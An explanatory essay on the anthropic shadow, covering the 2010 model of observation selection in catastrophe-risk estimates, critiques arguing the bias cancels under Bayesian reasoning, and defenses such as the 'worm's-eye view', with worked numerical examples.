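# The Anthropic Shadow: Critiques and Defenses

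## What the anthropic shadow claim says

The anthropic shadow is the set of possible past catastrophes that no present observer could discover, because any one of them would have prevented that observer from existing. The term also refers to the bias that some researchers think these missing events cause in risk estimates. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people who estimate the risk of extreme natural disasters from the historical record will systematically set it too low. Geologists can count craters and date the ash of old eruptions, but they could never find an omnicidal catastrophe, one that permanently ended life on Earth, because no geologists would have existed afterward. Observers on dangerous and safe planets alike will find no such catastrophe in their past, which raises the question of whether its absence tells them anything about the risk.

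The anthropic shadow is a proposed observation selection effect, a distortion in evidence that arises because someone has to exist to collect it. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, introduces the idea with a fishing net. Someone whose net lets small fish through learns nothing about small fish from a catch of a hundred large ones. His first example with observers concerns the origin of life. The fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth does not show that it evolves on most Earth-like planets, because observers will find themselves on a planet where it evolved however rare that is, provided it evolves somewhere. The anthropic shadow claim applies the same reasoning to the survival of observers.

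Both sides of the dispute use Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose a drawer holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and someone takes one out without looking. There are two hypotheses about which coin it is, and each has a prior, its probability before the evidence, of 1/2. The coin is then tossed three times and lands heads each time. The likelihood, the probability of that evidence if a given hypothesis is true, is 1/8 for the fair coin and 1 for the two-headed coin. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods, so even odds become 8 to 1 in favour of the two-headed coin, a probability of 8/9.

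### The 2010 model

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom begin with a single stretch of the past and one kind of disaster. P is the chance that the disaster happens in that period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. The evidence is the bare fact that we exist now. In the model this fact has a likelihood of 1 if there was no disaster and a likelihood of Q if there was one. For someone who knows P, Q and the fact of our existence, Bayes's theorem gives the probability that the disaster happened:

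PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The numerator is the chance that a disaster happens and leaves survivors. The denominator is the chance that there are survivors, whether or not a disaster happens.

Their worked example is an eruption on the scale of Toba, the Sumatran supervolcano that erupted about 74,000 years ago. They set P = 0.5 over a million years, and Q = 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have no such eruption. The other 500 do, and observers survive on 50 of them. Observers therefore exist on 550 planets, and 50 of these, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, 5.5 times as large.

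The figure is the same for a longer record. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a critique of the claim, runs the model over many generations, each with an independent chance P of an eruption, and writes F for the frequency of eruptions in the record. After two generations, 2,500 of 10,000 planets have had no eruption, 500 have survived exactly one and 25 have survived two. The average of F over these 3,025 planets is 1/11, and as the number of generations grows, F on the surviving planets clusters more tightly around that value. Few histories with many eruptions survive, because each eruption has a nine-in-ten chance of ending the history.

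Ćirković and colleagues call the ratio between the true chance and this smaller figure the overconfidence parameter, η:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

If disasters are never fatal, Q and η are both 1, and no correction is needed. η rises as disasters become deadlier. With P still at 0.5 but Q at 0.01, η is 50.5. η also rises as disasters become rarer. With Q at 0.1 and P at 0.01, it is about 9.9, close to its ceiling of 1/Q. η is therefore largest for events that are both rare and lethal, which most concern people who study extinction.

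The authors explain how they calculate η more clearly than what they infer from it. As η rises above 1, they write, inferences from the past become increasingly unreliable and we underestimate the probability of future catastrophes. In the Toba example, they say the eruption's real probability is 5.5 times "our initial estimate", but they don't specify whose estimate this is or how anyone arrived at it. Thomas, who finds their exact position "somewhat difficult to decipher", tentatively suggests that the estimate is the frequency in the record. On that reading, a geologist who finds eruptions in one period out of eleven should suspect that the true chance is closer to one half.

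Other passages in the 2010 paper support this reading. The authors distinguish an a priori distribution, the objective chances of events of each size, from an a posteriori distribution, which scientists build from traces such as craters and calderas. They say that only the first can be used for prediction, and that anyone who starts from the second must correct it for anthropic bias. People who took up the idea have understood it this way. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *anthropic shadow*, for example, attributes the underestimate to using observed frequencies at all.

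The claim therefore involves two steps. The first goes from a known chance to the record that survivors will typically find, and the second goes from the record we have found to the unknown chance. Critics accept the first step. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, calls it "certainly true", and Thomas derives the same 1/11 and the same 5.5. Critics dispute the second step, arguing that it leaves out what our survival itself indicates about the chance.

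The 2010 paper also gives a more general model, in which a planet faces several possible disasters whose probability and deadliness are both unknown. The share of planets that still have observers after N periods is (1 − P + PQ)^N, which is about 9 percent for the Toba figures and four periods. Ćirković and colleagues expected simulations of many such worlds to show that the two unknowns are "strongly biased" among survivors. This is also a statement in the forward direction, about what survivors are like.

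### Events that nobody survives

As Q approaches 0, η grows without limit. At Q = 0, every surviving planet has a record with F = 0, whether the chance per period was one in a thousand or nine in ten. A higher chance leaves fewer survivors but doesn't change their records. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity. This is the strongest form of the claim because it implies that the record has no value for such events, whereas in the Toba example the record only needed correcting.

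Ćirković and colleagues apply the anthropic shadow to a 1983 argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees. Some physicists had speculated that a particle accelerator might trigger a vacuum phase transition, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads outward, destroying everything it reaches. Hut and Rees replied that cosmic rays with energies far above those of any accelerator have struck the Earth and the Moon for some 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues answer that nobody could have observed their destruction, so their survival is not evidence that such collisions are safe. They find the same mistake in a safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva. They accept Hut and Rees's separate point that any conceivable accelerator would produce far fewer risky collisions than nature does.

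As originally stated, the claim covers only hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that remain uncertain enough, and whose estimated frequency depends largely on evidence from Earth. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares all meet these conditions to some degree. A collision with a passing black hole does not, because astronomers can estimate its probability from what they know of the solar neighbourhood, and that knowledge doesn't depend on Earth having escaped such a collision. Astronomers can also reduce the bias for supernovae by counting them in other galaxies.

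The shadow also depends on when a disaster happened. A large disaster long ago leaves time for life to recover and observers to evolve, but an equally large recent one does not. On a chart of severity against date, the unobservable events therefore fall in the corner for large, recent disasters. Ćirković and colleagues point out that the known impact craters leave roughly this corner empty. They say that no one could find the trace of a 100-kilometre object that struck within the last million years, so the absence of such a trace does not show that these impacts are extremely improbable. The empty corner is only weak evidence of a bias, however, because large impacts are rare on any account and a short recent window would probably contain none even if observers could survive them.

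### Related worries about survival

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) described the idea before it had this name. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, they wrote that life's survival for nearly four billion years gives "a false sense of security". They argued that the average cosmic neighbourhood might still be sterilised every 10,000 years, and our planet might have been extremely lucky. For most disasters, they found evidence free of this problem in other planets and old stars, which are still intact. This check does not work for vacuum decay, another name for the vacuum phase transition, because the destruction travels at the speed of light and nobody sees it coming.

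For that case they used the age of the Earth rather than relying on survival alone. If sterilising events arrive at random, once every τ years on average, a region of space remains unharmed for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. The expected distribution of formation times among observers is the ordinary distribution for habitable planets multiplied by e^(−t/τ), where t is now the time of formation. The unknown time that observers take to evolve drops out because it contributes only a constant factor. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which gave Tegmark and Bostrom a reassuring estimate. They could rule out a τ below 2.5 billion years at 95 percent confidence, and one below 1.1 billion at 99.9 percent.

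In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the natural extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million, so they treated this rate as an upper bound that is almost certain to hold. They then raised the objection to their own method. If human existence required ten million years without an asteroid impact, every human would find such a period in the past, whatever the true impact rate, and an estimate based on that period could mislead.

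To measure the possible bias, they modelled the time a species needs to become capable of studying its own past, and recalculated the likelihoods given that humanity had reached that stage. If a species reaches the stage through a single chance step, the bounds shift by less than a factor of two, however slow the step, because under a very high extinction rate the few species that get there do so quickly and have a short past. A long past is therefore still evidence against high rates. The bias is severe only if reaching the stage early is impossible or nearly so. If the stage takes exactly 200,000 years, for example, survival for 200,000 years provides no information about μ in their calculation. They judged such a rigid timetable implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe. They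 concluded that major bias is unlikely, a much milder position than that of the 2010 paper.

The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the three, has also compared the shadow to survivorship bias, the error of treating those who survived an event as typical of everyone who faced it. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a 2020 interview, he noted that a species facing a 1 percent risk per century would have almost no chance of lasting 2,000 centuries; the chance is about two in a billion. He granted that if many planets faced high risks, the lucky survivors could wrongly infer from their long past that their risk was low. But he argued that the length of our past is still informative, because observers could have found themselves with a shorter one. When an interviewer objected that a younger humanity might not have been clever enough to ask the question, Ord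 said the answer involved "reference classes", which he found confusing.

### Self-location and the Doomsday Argument

Reference classes are part of the theory of self-locating evidence, which is evidence about who, where or when one is rather than about what the world contains. Under Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random member of a chosen class of actual observers, called the reference class. In his example, a world consists of a hundred prison cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90 percent confident of being in a blue cell.

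SSA treats a person as drawn from a set of observers, called the reference class, but does not specify who belongs to it. Suppose the ten red cells hold newborn babies. The answer remains 90 percent if babies belong to the class, but becomes 100 percent if the class includes only people able to consider the question.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) treats one's own existence as evidence for worlds with more observers, in proportion to their number. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a world contains 10 people or 100. Under SIA, a person who knows only that they exist should favour the larger world by 10 to 1. Under SSA, existence alone leaves the odds even, because both worlds contain people.

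The Doomsday Argument applies SSA to the whole of human history. Suppose that humanity will number either 10 people or 100, with even prior odds, and that you learn you were the seventh person born. If the reference class includes all humans, the likelihood of that birth rank is 1/10 in the short history and 1/100 in the long one, so the odds become 10 to 1 for the short history. The shift could be far greater for the real human future, because, as *Universal Doomsday* (2013) notes, a civilisation that spreads to other planets might contain a billion times as many people as one that ends soon. SIA cancels the shift because it favours the long history by 10 to 1 before birth rank is considered, which brings the final odds back to even. According to the reference entry *Self-Indication Assumption*, Dennis Dieks proposed the assumption in 1992 to cancel this shift.

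The anthropic shadow is easy to confuse with the Doomsday Argument because both are pessimistic and both appeal to the position of observers. The Doomsday Argument concerns our place among all observers, past and future. It requires our birth rank but no geological evidence, and it applies to extinction from any cause. The anthropic shadow concerns how to read the past record of a particular hazard, and the size of the proposed correction depends on how deadly that hazard is. For a kind of eruption that never kills everyone, Q is 1 and there is no anthropic shadow, but the Doomsday Argument is unaffected.

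## Why critics say the bias cancels out

In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford imagines a planet where catastrophes never kill everyone. They strike at random, with probability P per period, and each one has probability 1 − Q of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. After many periods the sky is still blue, and the inhabitants estimate P by counting the catastrophes in their geological record. Planets with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes, on average, than P would predict, but Crisford shows that it is a mistake to conclude that an estimate based on the record will be too low. That reasoning has the same form as the anthropic shadow claim.

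The warning is incomplete because a blue sky is itself evidence for a low P, since a sky is more likely to stay blue if catastrophes are rare. Once the sky is known to be blue, a record with frequency F is evidence for a P above F, because blue-skied planets tend to have unusually few catastrophes in their records. These two effects cancel exactly, so the inhabitants should keep the estimate they would have made from the record without knowing the sky's colour.

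The cancellation follows from the likelihood of everything the inhabitants know, which is the probability of a blue sky together with a record of frequency f. Writing Pr(X | Y) for the probability of X given Y, this likelihood can be split as follows:

Pr(blue and F = f | P) = Pr(F = f | P) × Pr(blue | F = f)

A record of n periods with catastrophe frequency f contains fn catastrophes, and the sky stays blue through all of them with probability Q^(fn). This factor does not depend on P, the probability of a catastrophe in each period, so it multiplies the likelihood of every value of P by the same amount and cancels out when those values are compared. The remaining likelihood, Pr(F = f | P), is the same as for n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability P.

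The same quantity can also be split in a way that makes the supposed bias visible:

Pr(blue and F = f | P) = Pr(blue | P) × Pr(F = f | blue, P)

Pr(F = f | blue, P) is largest for a value of P above f, as the warning implies, but Pr(blue | P) is larger when P is small. Both ways of factoring the likelihood are equivalent, so these two effects must cancel exactly. Someone who raises the estimate because the sky is blue has used Pr(F = f | blue, P) but left out Pr(blue | P).

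Crisford also put the argument as a chain of causes in a comment on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a blog post that relies on the anthropic shadow. P affects whether we exist only by affecting whether catastrophes happen. Anyone who already knows which catastrophes happened therefore learns nothing more about P from being alive. The result for the blue sky then also applies to extinction, provided that being alive counts as evidence in the way a blue sky does, which defenders of the shadow dispute.

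### Eleven periods and one eruption

The two effects are easy to calculate for the Toba figures. Suppose the chance of surviving an eruption is Q = 0.1, and a planet's inhabitants find one eruption in 11 periods. They compare two hypotheses: P = 1/2, which the anthropic shadow correction would suggest, and P = 1/11, the frequency in the record.

In the 2010 model, a planet's chance of surviving each period is 0.55 if P is 1/2 and about 0.918 if P is 1/11. Raising these to the eleventh power gives the chance of surviving all 11 periods. Among the survivors, the chance that any given period contains an eruption is 1/11 if P is 1/2 and 1/101 if P is 1/11.

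| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival for 11 periods | 0.14% | 39.1% | 281 to 1 for P = 1/11 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 38.6% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for P = 1/2 |
| Survival and exactly one eruption | 0.054% | 3.86% | 72 to 1 for P = 1/11 |
| One head in 11 tosses of a coin with chance P of heads | 0.54% | 38.6% | 72 to 1 for P = 1/11 |

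Given survival, the record does favour P = 1/2, by 3.9 to 1. But survival itself favours P = 1/11 by 281 to 1, so together they favour P = 1/11 by 72 to 1. The coin example, which involves no deaths, gives the same ratio. Its probabilities are ten times larger than the planet's because the planet's one eruption also had to spare the inhabitants, which had a 0.1 chance of happening under either hypothesis.

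Thomas reaches the same result through three statements. (A) Life's long survival is evidence that potentially omnicidal events are rare. (B) Given that survival, the historical frequency is evidence for a true rate higher than the frequency. (C) The two effects cancel, so the record as a whole supports a rate close to the observed one. He also gives a formula for the value of P that the record best supports once survival is taken for granted:

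f₀ = f / (Q + (1 − Q)f)

With f = 1/11 and Q = 0.1, the 5.5-fold correction gives f₀ = 1/2. Thomas accepts that learning the frequency would shift a survivor's beliefs toward f₀, but he denies that they should end up there, because the survivor starts with a strong prior belief that P is near zero.

He calls the error base-rate neglect, which means drawing a conclusion from one piece of evidence while ignoring how probable the hypothesis already was. He illustrates it with a medical test. Suppose that 999 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease, and that the test misses 1 percent of ill people but never gives a healthy person a positive result. About ten ill people will test negative, along with the one healthy person. A negative result is strong evidence of health, yet someone who receives one still has about a 10 in 11 chance of being ill. In the eruption example, the base rate comes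 from survival.

The correction still fails with a longer record. If the planet has two eruptions in 22 periods, the record given survival favours P = 1/2 by about 15 to 1, up from 3.9 to 1. But survival for 22 periods favours P = 1/11 by about 79,000 to 1, so the net ratio in favour of P = 1/11 rises to roughly 5,150 to 1. The order in which the inhabitants learn these facts makes no difference either. If they learn about the eruptions first, they immediately estimate P at near 1/11, and learning that none was fatal does not change that estimate.

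Ćirković and colleagues were right that P = 1/2 should lead us to expect F near 1/11 among survivors, but it does not follow that F = 1/11 should lead us to believe P is near 1/2. If there were a million planets with each value of P, about 1,390 of the dangerous planets would survive, and 540 of these would have exactly one eruption in their past, the most common record among them. About 391,000 of the safer planets would survive, and 38,600 of these would have one eruption. An observer who finds one eruption could therefore be on any of about 39,100 planets, of which fewer than 1.4 percent are dangerous. The observer needs to know what share of planets with this record are dangerous, and the 1/11 calculation gives only the typical record on dangerous planets.

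*"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses simulations to reach the conclusion that critics reject. It describes 100,000 simulated worlds facing disasters that killed from 2 to 100 percent of the population, with each type of disaster having a 1 percent chance of happening every year. In a version where severe disasters also slowed later growth, average observers who relied on their own history put the chance of the worst survivable disasters at about half its real value. The post concludes that real people should expect a similar error. But every simulated world had the same disaster rates, so survival could not distinguish a safe world from a dangerous one. To test whether people with our record should raise their estimate, a simulation would have to vary the rates and then group worlds by their records.

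The same reasoning applies to events that nobody survives, for which Ćirković and colleagues gave the record no weight. Thomas agrees that the absence of fatal eruptions adds nothing for someone who already knows that life has survived. All the evidence about P then comes from survival itself, and a long history of survival strongly favours a P close to zero. The observed frequency of zero is probably still too low, since P cannot be negative and may be slightly positive. The same is true of the observed frequency of heads when a coin lands tails 1,000 times in a row, even though no observation selection effect is involved.

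### The published corrections

Thomas applies this reasoning to two studies that tried to correct for the anthropic shadow. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues first counted all 200,000 years of human survival as evidence, which favours an annual extinction rate μ of 10⁻⁸ over one of 7 × 10⁻⁵ by about a million to one. They then recalculated the likelihood, assuming that humans become observers at some point.

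Their fixed-timetable model shows most clearly what this removes. Suppose that a species always needs a time t_obs to become an observer. The adjusted likelihood is then the chance of surviving 200,000 years, given survival for t_obs:

e^(−μ(200,000 − t_obs))

If t_obs, the time a species needs to become an observer, is 190,000 years, only the last 10,000 years count as evidence, and the million-to-one ratio falls to about 2 to 1. If t_obs is the full 200,000 years, no evidence is left. But a species that needs 200,000 years to become an observer must first survive that long, and at the higher extinction rate its chance of doing so is less than one in a million. The calculation takes this survival as given instead of counting it as evidence against high extinction rates.

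Thomas finds that the adjusted likelihood also omits the fact that humans have already become observers. It assumes only that they do so at some point before they go extinct. He therefore calculates the probability that humans survive for 200,000 years and become observers within that time. This equals e^(−200,000μ) multiplied by the chance that a species that survives that long becomes an observer in that time. That chance depends on how quickly language, writing and science develop. In the study's own model it doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio, which is again a million to one.

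The practical difference is modest because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already rejected the fixed timetable, and their single-step model changed the strictest bound only from about 1 in 14,000 per year to 1 in 12,000. They also checked the bound against evidence from other species, which depends much less on our own survival. Their highest fossil-based estimate for mammals was 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Both figures imply an extinction risk well below the uncorrected bound. Thomas's argument supports their conclusion without needing to show that a fixed timetable is implausible.

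Tegmark and Bostrom's correction also made their estimate more pessimistic than necessary. They relied on the Earth's late formation instead of its survival, which gave a lower bound of 2.5 billion years for τ, the average time between events such as vacuum decay. Thomas again includes the Earth's survival. The chance of no vacuum decay in 13.7 billion years is e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years, and it falls to 5 percent when τ is a little over 4.5. His lower bound is therefore 4.5 billion years. He describes 13.7 billion years as the Earth's age, but it is the age of the universe. This error does not affect his result, because vacuum decay at any point since the Big Bang would have destroyed the Earth or prevented it from forming.

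The two bounds differ by less than a factor of two, but survival alone counts for much more under Thomas's method. Tegmark and Bostrom left open the possibility that sterilising events come every 10,000 years. At that rate, the chance of escaping them for 13.7 billion years would be e^(−1,370,000), so on Thomas's account survival effectively rules out that rate.

Thomas's paper has appeared only as a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, dated September 2024. None of the authors he criticises seems to have published a reply, but Thomas thanks Toby Ord, who co-wrote the extinction-rate study, for comments on the paper.

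### Hazards without a long record

These models assume that the risk per period stays constant, as it roughly might for asteroids or supervolcanoes. For a new hazard, a few years of survival is very weak evidence about the risk, even without an anthropic shadow. If the annual extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving the hazard's first five years is e^(−5μ), which is about 61 percent at a rate of 10 percent and 95 percent at a rate of 1 percent. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by only 1.6 to 1. The chance of survival would take about 30 years to fall to 5 percent at the 10 percent rate, and about 300 years at the 1 percent rate.

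A hazard that grows over time is even harder to judge from the record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that their method can handle a changing rate, but it then bounds only the average rate over the past. Four years at an annual risk of 0.1 percent would leave almost the same record whether the risk in the fifth year was 0.1 percent or 20 percent.

They therefore exclude nuclear war, human-caused climate change, biotechnology and artificial general intelligence from their bounds. As an example, they cite John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war was between one in three and even. If one such war in 1,000 caused human extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their strictest bound on the annual natural rate. The natural record still gives some information about risks that combine natural and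 human causes. Anyone who claims that a natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction must also believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous.

Particle accelerators differ from most new technologies because cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years. Tegmark and Bostrom used an earlier safety report's estimate that nature would trigger any disaster from such collisions at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would. Combined with their limit of about one such disaster per billion years from natural causes, this estimate puts the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion. Their bounds don't cover engineered microorganisms, which have no comparable natural record.

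Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors argue that the shadow makes new human-made stresses more worrying. They think the world may be more fragile than its history suggests, and runaway warming more probable, because survival bias leads people to misjudge where climate tipping points lie. If Crisford and Thomas are right, a long stable past is evidence that the climate withstands the natural disturbances it has met. It remains weak evidence about disturbances outside that range, but this is an ordinary problem of extrapolation that would exist even without survival bias.

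The dispute also comes up in arguments about failed predictions of doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as disasters that were supposed to end civilisation, and presents fear of artificial intelligence as the latest example. The political scientist Ryan Briggs made a related argument about religious prophecies, which he said the case for AI risk closely resembles. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* replied to Briggs that we could only ever notice the predictions that failed, so "doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

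Crisford argues that the failed predictions do count against the preachers. If ten independent disasters each had an even chance of ending the world, the chance that none of them would do so was less than 1 in 1,000. Many of the disasters on Palladium's list, such as mass starvation and wars over resources, would also have left survivors to record that the forecasters were right, so the shadow could hide little of them even if it were real. According to the LessWrong post that presents the simulations, even an all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

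Forecasters' poor record is only indirect evidence about AI. It can justify more scepticism toward the next forecast, particularly if it resembles earlier ones, but the failure of predicted famines to occur does not show how risky a different technology is. In the comments on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, its author made the more modest claim that failed predictions give little reason to dismiss future ones, which does not depend on the anthropic shadow. Briggs reported a reply he considered underrated, that the risk from AI may be real but hard to describe, and that people may explain it through religious stories because those are the ones they know.

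## Does it matter that we could not have observed our own extinction?

The inhabitants of the blue-skied planet could have lived to see a green sky, but nobody could live to see the end of all life. Defenders of the anthropic shadow argue that this difference prevents the cancellation. They say that people who could only have observed their own survival must take it as given rather than count it as evidence that catastrophes are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned this way when they declined to rely on the Earth's survival alone.

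Jonas Moss, in a comment on *Against Anthropic Shadow*, put the defence into mathematical form. From a "bird's-eye view", an observer sees the record of every planet, whatever happened to its sky. From a "worm's-eye view", the observer cannot live under a green sky, and so sees only the records of planets where the sky stayed blue. Moss argued that we are in the worm's position and must use the probability of the record given survival. For a record of n periods with eruption frequency f, this is:

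Pr(F = f | alive, P) = Pr(F = f | P) × Q^(fn) / (1 − P + PQ)^n

The denominator is a planet's chance of surviving all n periods. It is larger when P is small, so dividing by it counts against the safer hypotheses. For the planet with one eruption in 11 periods, the division leaves a ratio of 3.9 to 1 in favour of P = 1/2 and discards the ratio of 281 to 1 against it. For eruptions that nobody survives, it discards all the evidence. The dispute is about whether our survival justifies this division.

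### Nets and centenarians

Thomas returns to Bostrom's fishing net example to test whether it matters that someone could not have had other evidence. In his version, Sarah knows that her net has six-inch holes, so she learns little about smaller fish from a catch of large ones. If she did not know the size of the holes, the same catch would be some evidence that the pond held few small fish.

Suppose Sarah also knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The large holes are then strong evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish with either net, but she should draw different conclusions from the two.

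Thomas makes the same point about survivorship bias. David seeks out ten centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet, none of whom has had a fatal heart attack. This tells him little about the diet, because he could probably have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet. If one diet gave people a 1 percent chance of reaching 100 and another gave them 2 percent, ten survivors out of ten would favour the second diet by 1,024 to 1. The two groups might look identical, and the evidence differs only because of how David found them.

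Thomas accepts that neither group is exactly like the Earth. Moss compared us to someone outside the universe who receives a single world from a supplier. The supplier draws worlds until one has a blue sky, then delivers it. The recipient should ignore the sky's colour, because a blue-skied world would have arrived however common catastrophes were. David's search for centenarians works the same way.

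Crisford replied that we had no guarantee of a world. If there is only one inhabited planet and a catastrophe destroys its life, nothing replaces it. Moss had noticed this difference but doubted that it mattered, because the dead can't analyse anything. The comparison is closer if there are many inhabited planets, but the conclusion then depends on which theory of self-location we accept.

In a forum discussion of Thomas's paper, the writer Scott Alexander noted that life on Earth does not show that most planets can support life. He asked why selection effects would distort our estimates of favourable conditions but not of disasters. The economist Philip Trammell answered that Earth's long record is evidence about this planet alone, and suggests that it is hospitable and that its supervolcanoes rarely erupt.

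### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

Thomas's main argument compares two people who differ in whether they could have observed the extinction of life on Earth. Jack belongs to the nth generation on Earth, where any eruption may end life. Jill belongs to the nth generation on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and she has learned all about Earth's history. If an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, Jill would have found a dead planet, but Jack would never have existed. Both know Q, the chance of surviving an eruption, and want to estimate P. The argument has four premises:

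1. Jill should estimate P at close to f, the frequency in the record. She could have seen life on Earth end, just as the inhabitants of the other planet could have seen a green sky.
2. Jack and Jill can share all their evidence about the world. They both know how eruptions arise, how many there have been, and that Jack is the nth Earthling and Jill the nth Martian. Each also knows "I exist" and "I am Jack or Jill".
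3. The only relevant difference left is that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill".
4. Given everything they share, "I am Jack" is equally probable whatever the value of P.

Jack should therefore make the same estimate as Jill. The argument does not depend on the fact that only Jill could have seen the Earth die. That fact concerns evidence she might have had, and Thomas holds that people should judge by the evidence they do have.

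Jack may seem to know without looking that no eruption was fatal, since he would not exist if one had been. Thomas replies that Jack knows this only because he knows there is an nth Earthling, which Jill also knows. Before learning where he lived, Jack could not have ruled out being Jill.

Suppose that life on Earth has a 90 percent chance of reaching the nth generation if P is low and a 10 percent chance if P is high, and that the two values are equally likely beforehand. In 100 histories of each kind, Jill finds the Earth alive in 90 of the safer histories and 10 of the more dangerous ones, so if she finds it alive, she should favour the low value by 9 to 1. Jack exists in the same 100 histories where Jill finds the Earth alive, but if he took his survival as given, he would stay at even odds. He and Jill could then share everything they knew about eruptions by radio and still disagree.

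A defender who accepts Jill's estimate has to deny the fourth premise. For Jack to stay at even odds, "I am Jack" would have to be nine times as probable if P is high as if P is low, even for someone who already knows that both people exist. Thomas sees no reason for this. The shared evidence always leaves two possibilities, "I am Jack" and "I am Jill", and he gives each a probability of one half. Some Bayesians give people more freedom to choose their starting probabilities, which might let Jack treat "I am Jack" as evidence for a high P. But they would have to give Jill the same freedom with "I am Jill", so Jack's inability to observe extinction would still make no difference.

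Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion of Thomas's paper, thought the comparison also holds under SSA, as long as Jack and Jill use the same reference class and it treats them alike. A defender could reject this condition, but would need a reason to treat an Earthling and a Martian differently. Finnveden also noted that SSA and SIA can give Jill different estimates, because P affects how many observers there are. She and Jack might then agree on a value other than f. The number of observers would explain the change, since they would agree even though only Jill could have observed extinction.

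### Two guns and a jar

Philosophers debating fine-tuning, the apparent fitness of the physical constants for life, had already asked whether our existence can count as evidence. Elliott Sober held that an observation selection effect undermines the argument from fine-tuning to a designer. Jonathan Weisberg, in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005), replied that Sober's view would also forbid plainly correct inferences in ordinary cases. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed being shot dead, but can still reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Weisberg thought Sober was confused about which facts to treat as background when judging how probable the evidence was.

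Crisford's example in *Against Anthropic Shadow* replaces the firing squad with two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, points it at their head, pulls the trigger and survives. By Bayes's theorem, the odds are 999 to 1 that the player picked the safer gun. If the player must take survival as given, however, the odds remain even. Moss defended the answer of even odds, and said that people should not trust their intuitions about probability, least of all in puzzles about their own existence.

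Crisford then asked what the player should do in a second round. Someone who has learned nothing about the guns should be indifferent between keeping the same gun and switching, so a trivial reward would be enough to make them switch. An outside observer can calculate each strategy's chance of surviving both rounds:

- A player who keeps the same gun survives with probability ½ × (0.999² + 0.001²), or about 50 percent.
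- A player who switches fires each gun once and survives with probability 0.999 × 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000.

The same choice could arise with planets. Suppose one of two planets has far more catastrophes than the other, but the inhabitants of both don't know which. Inhabitants who find few catastrophes in their own planet's past should stay there. Correcting for an anthropic shadow could persuade them to move to the more dangerous planet.

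Crisford claimed only that another approach is better for making decisions, and did not claim to have proved the worm's-eye view wrong. Moss found the objection convincing and withdrew the original argument. Someone using the worm's-eye method takes survival as certain when estimating the risk, but has to treat death as possible when choosing what to do next, which Moss called incoherent. Moss was still "uncomfortable pretending we could have observed non-existence".

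Will Howard raised a similar objection to Thomas with a game. In each round, a game master draws a ball from a jar and puts it back. A red ball means extinction, and a green one means play continues. After an unknown number of rounds, the player must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 percent chance of extinction. Jack faces the risk throughout. Jill watches the earlier draws safely and faces the risk only in the final round. Both initially expect a 15 percent chance of red, but the true chance is 20 percent.

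Howard pointed out that Jack gets to choose only if every ball has been green. If he updates in the ordinary way after many rounds, he will always think the jar is safe and choose another draw, even when that is more dangerous than the fixed option. Jill will usually have seen some red balls, so her choice depends on the true risk. Howard concluded that Jack should stay closer to his original estimate.

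Finnveden replied that decisions depend on beliefs and preferences, so if Jack and Jill had seen the same draws and wanted the same thing, Howard needed to explain why their beliefs should differ or why the same beliefs should lead to different choices. Howard then simulated the game and found that ordinary updating gave Jack the best strategy in all the settings he tried. He withdrew the objection, though he had not proved that there were no exceptions.

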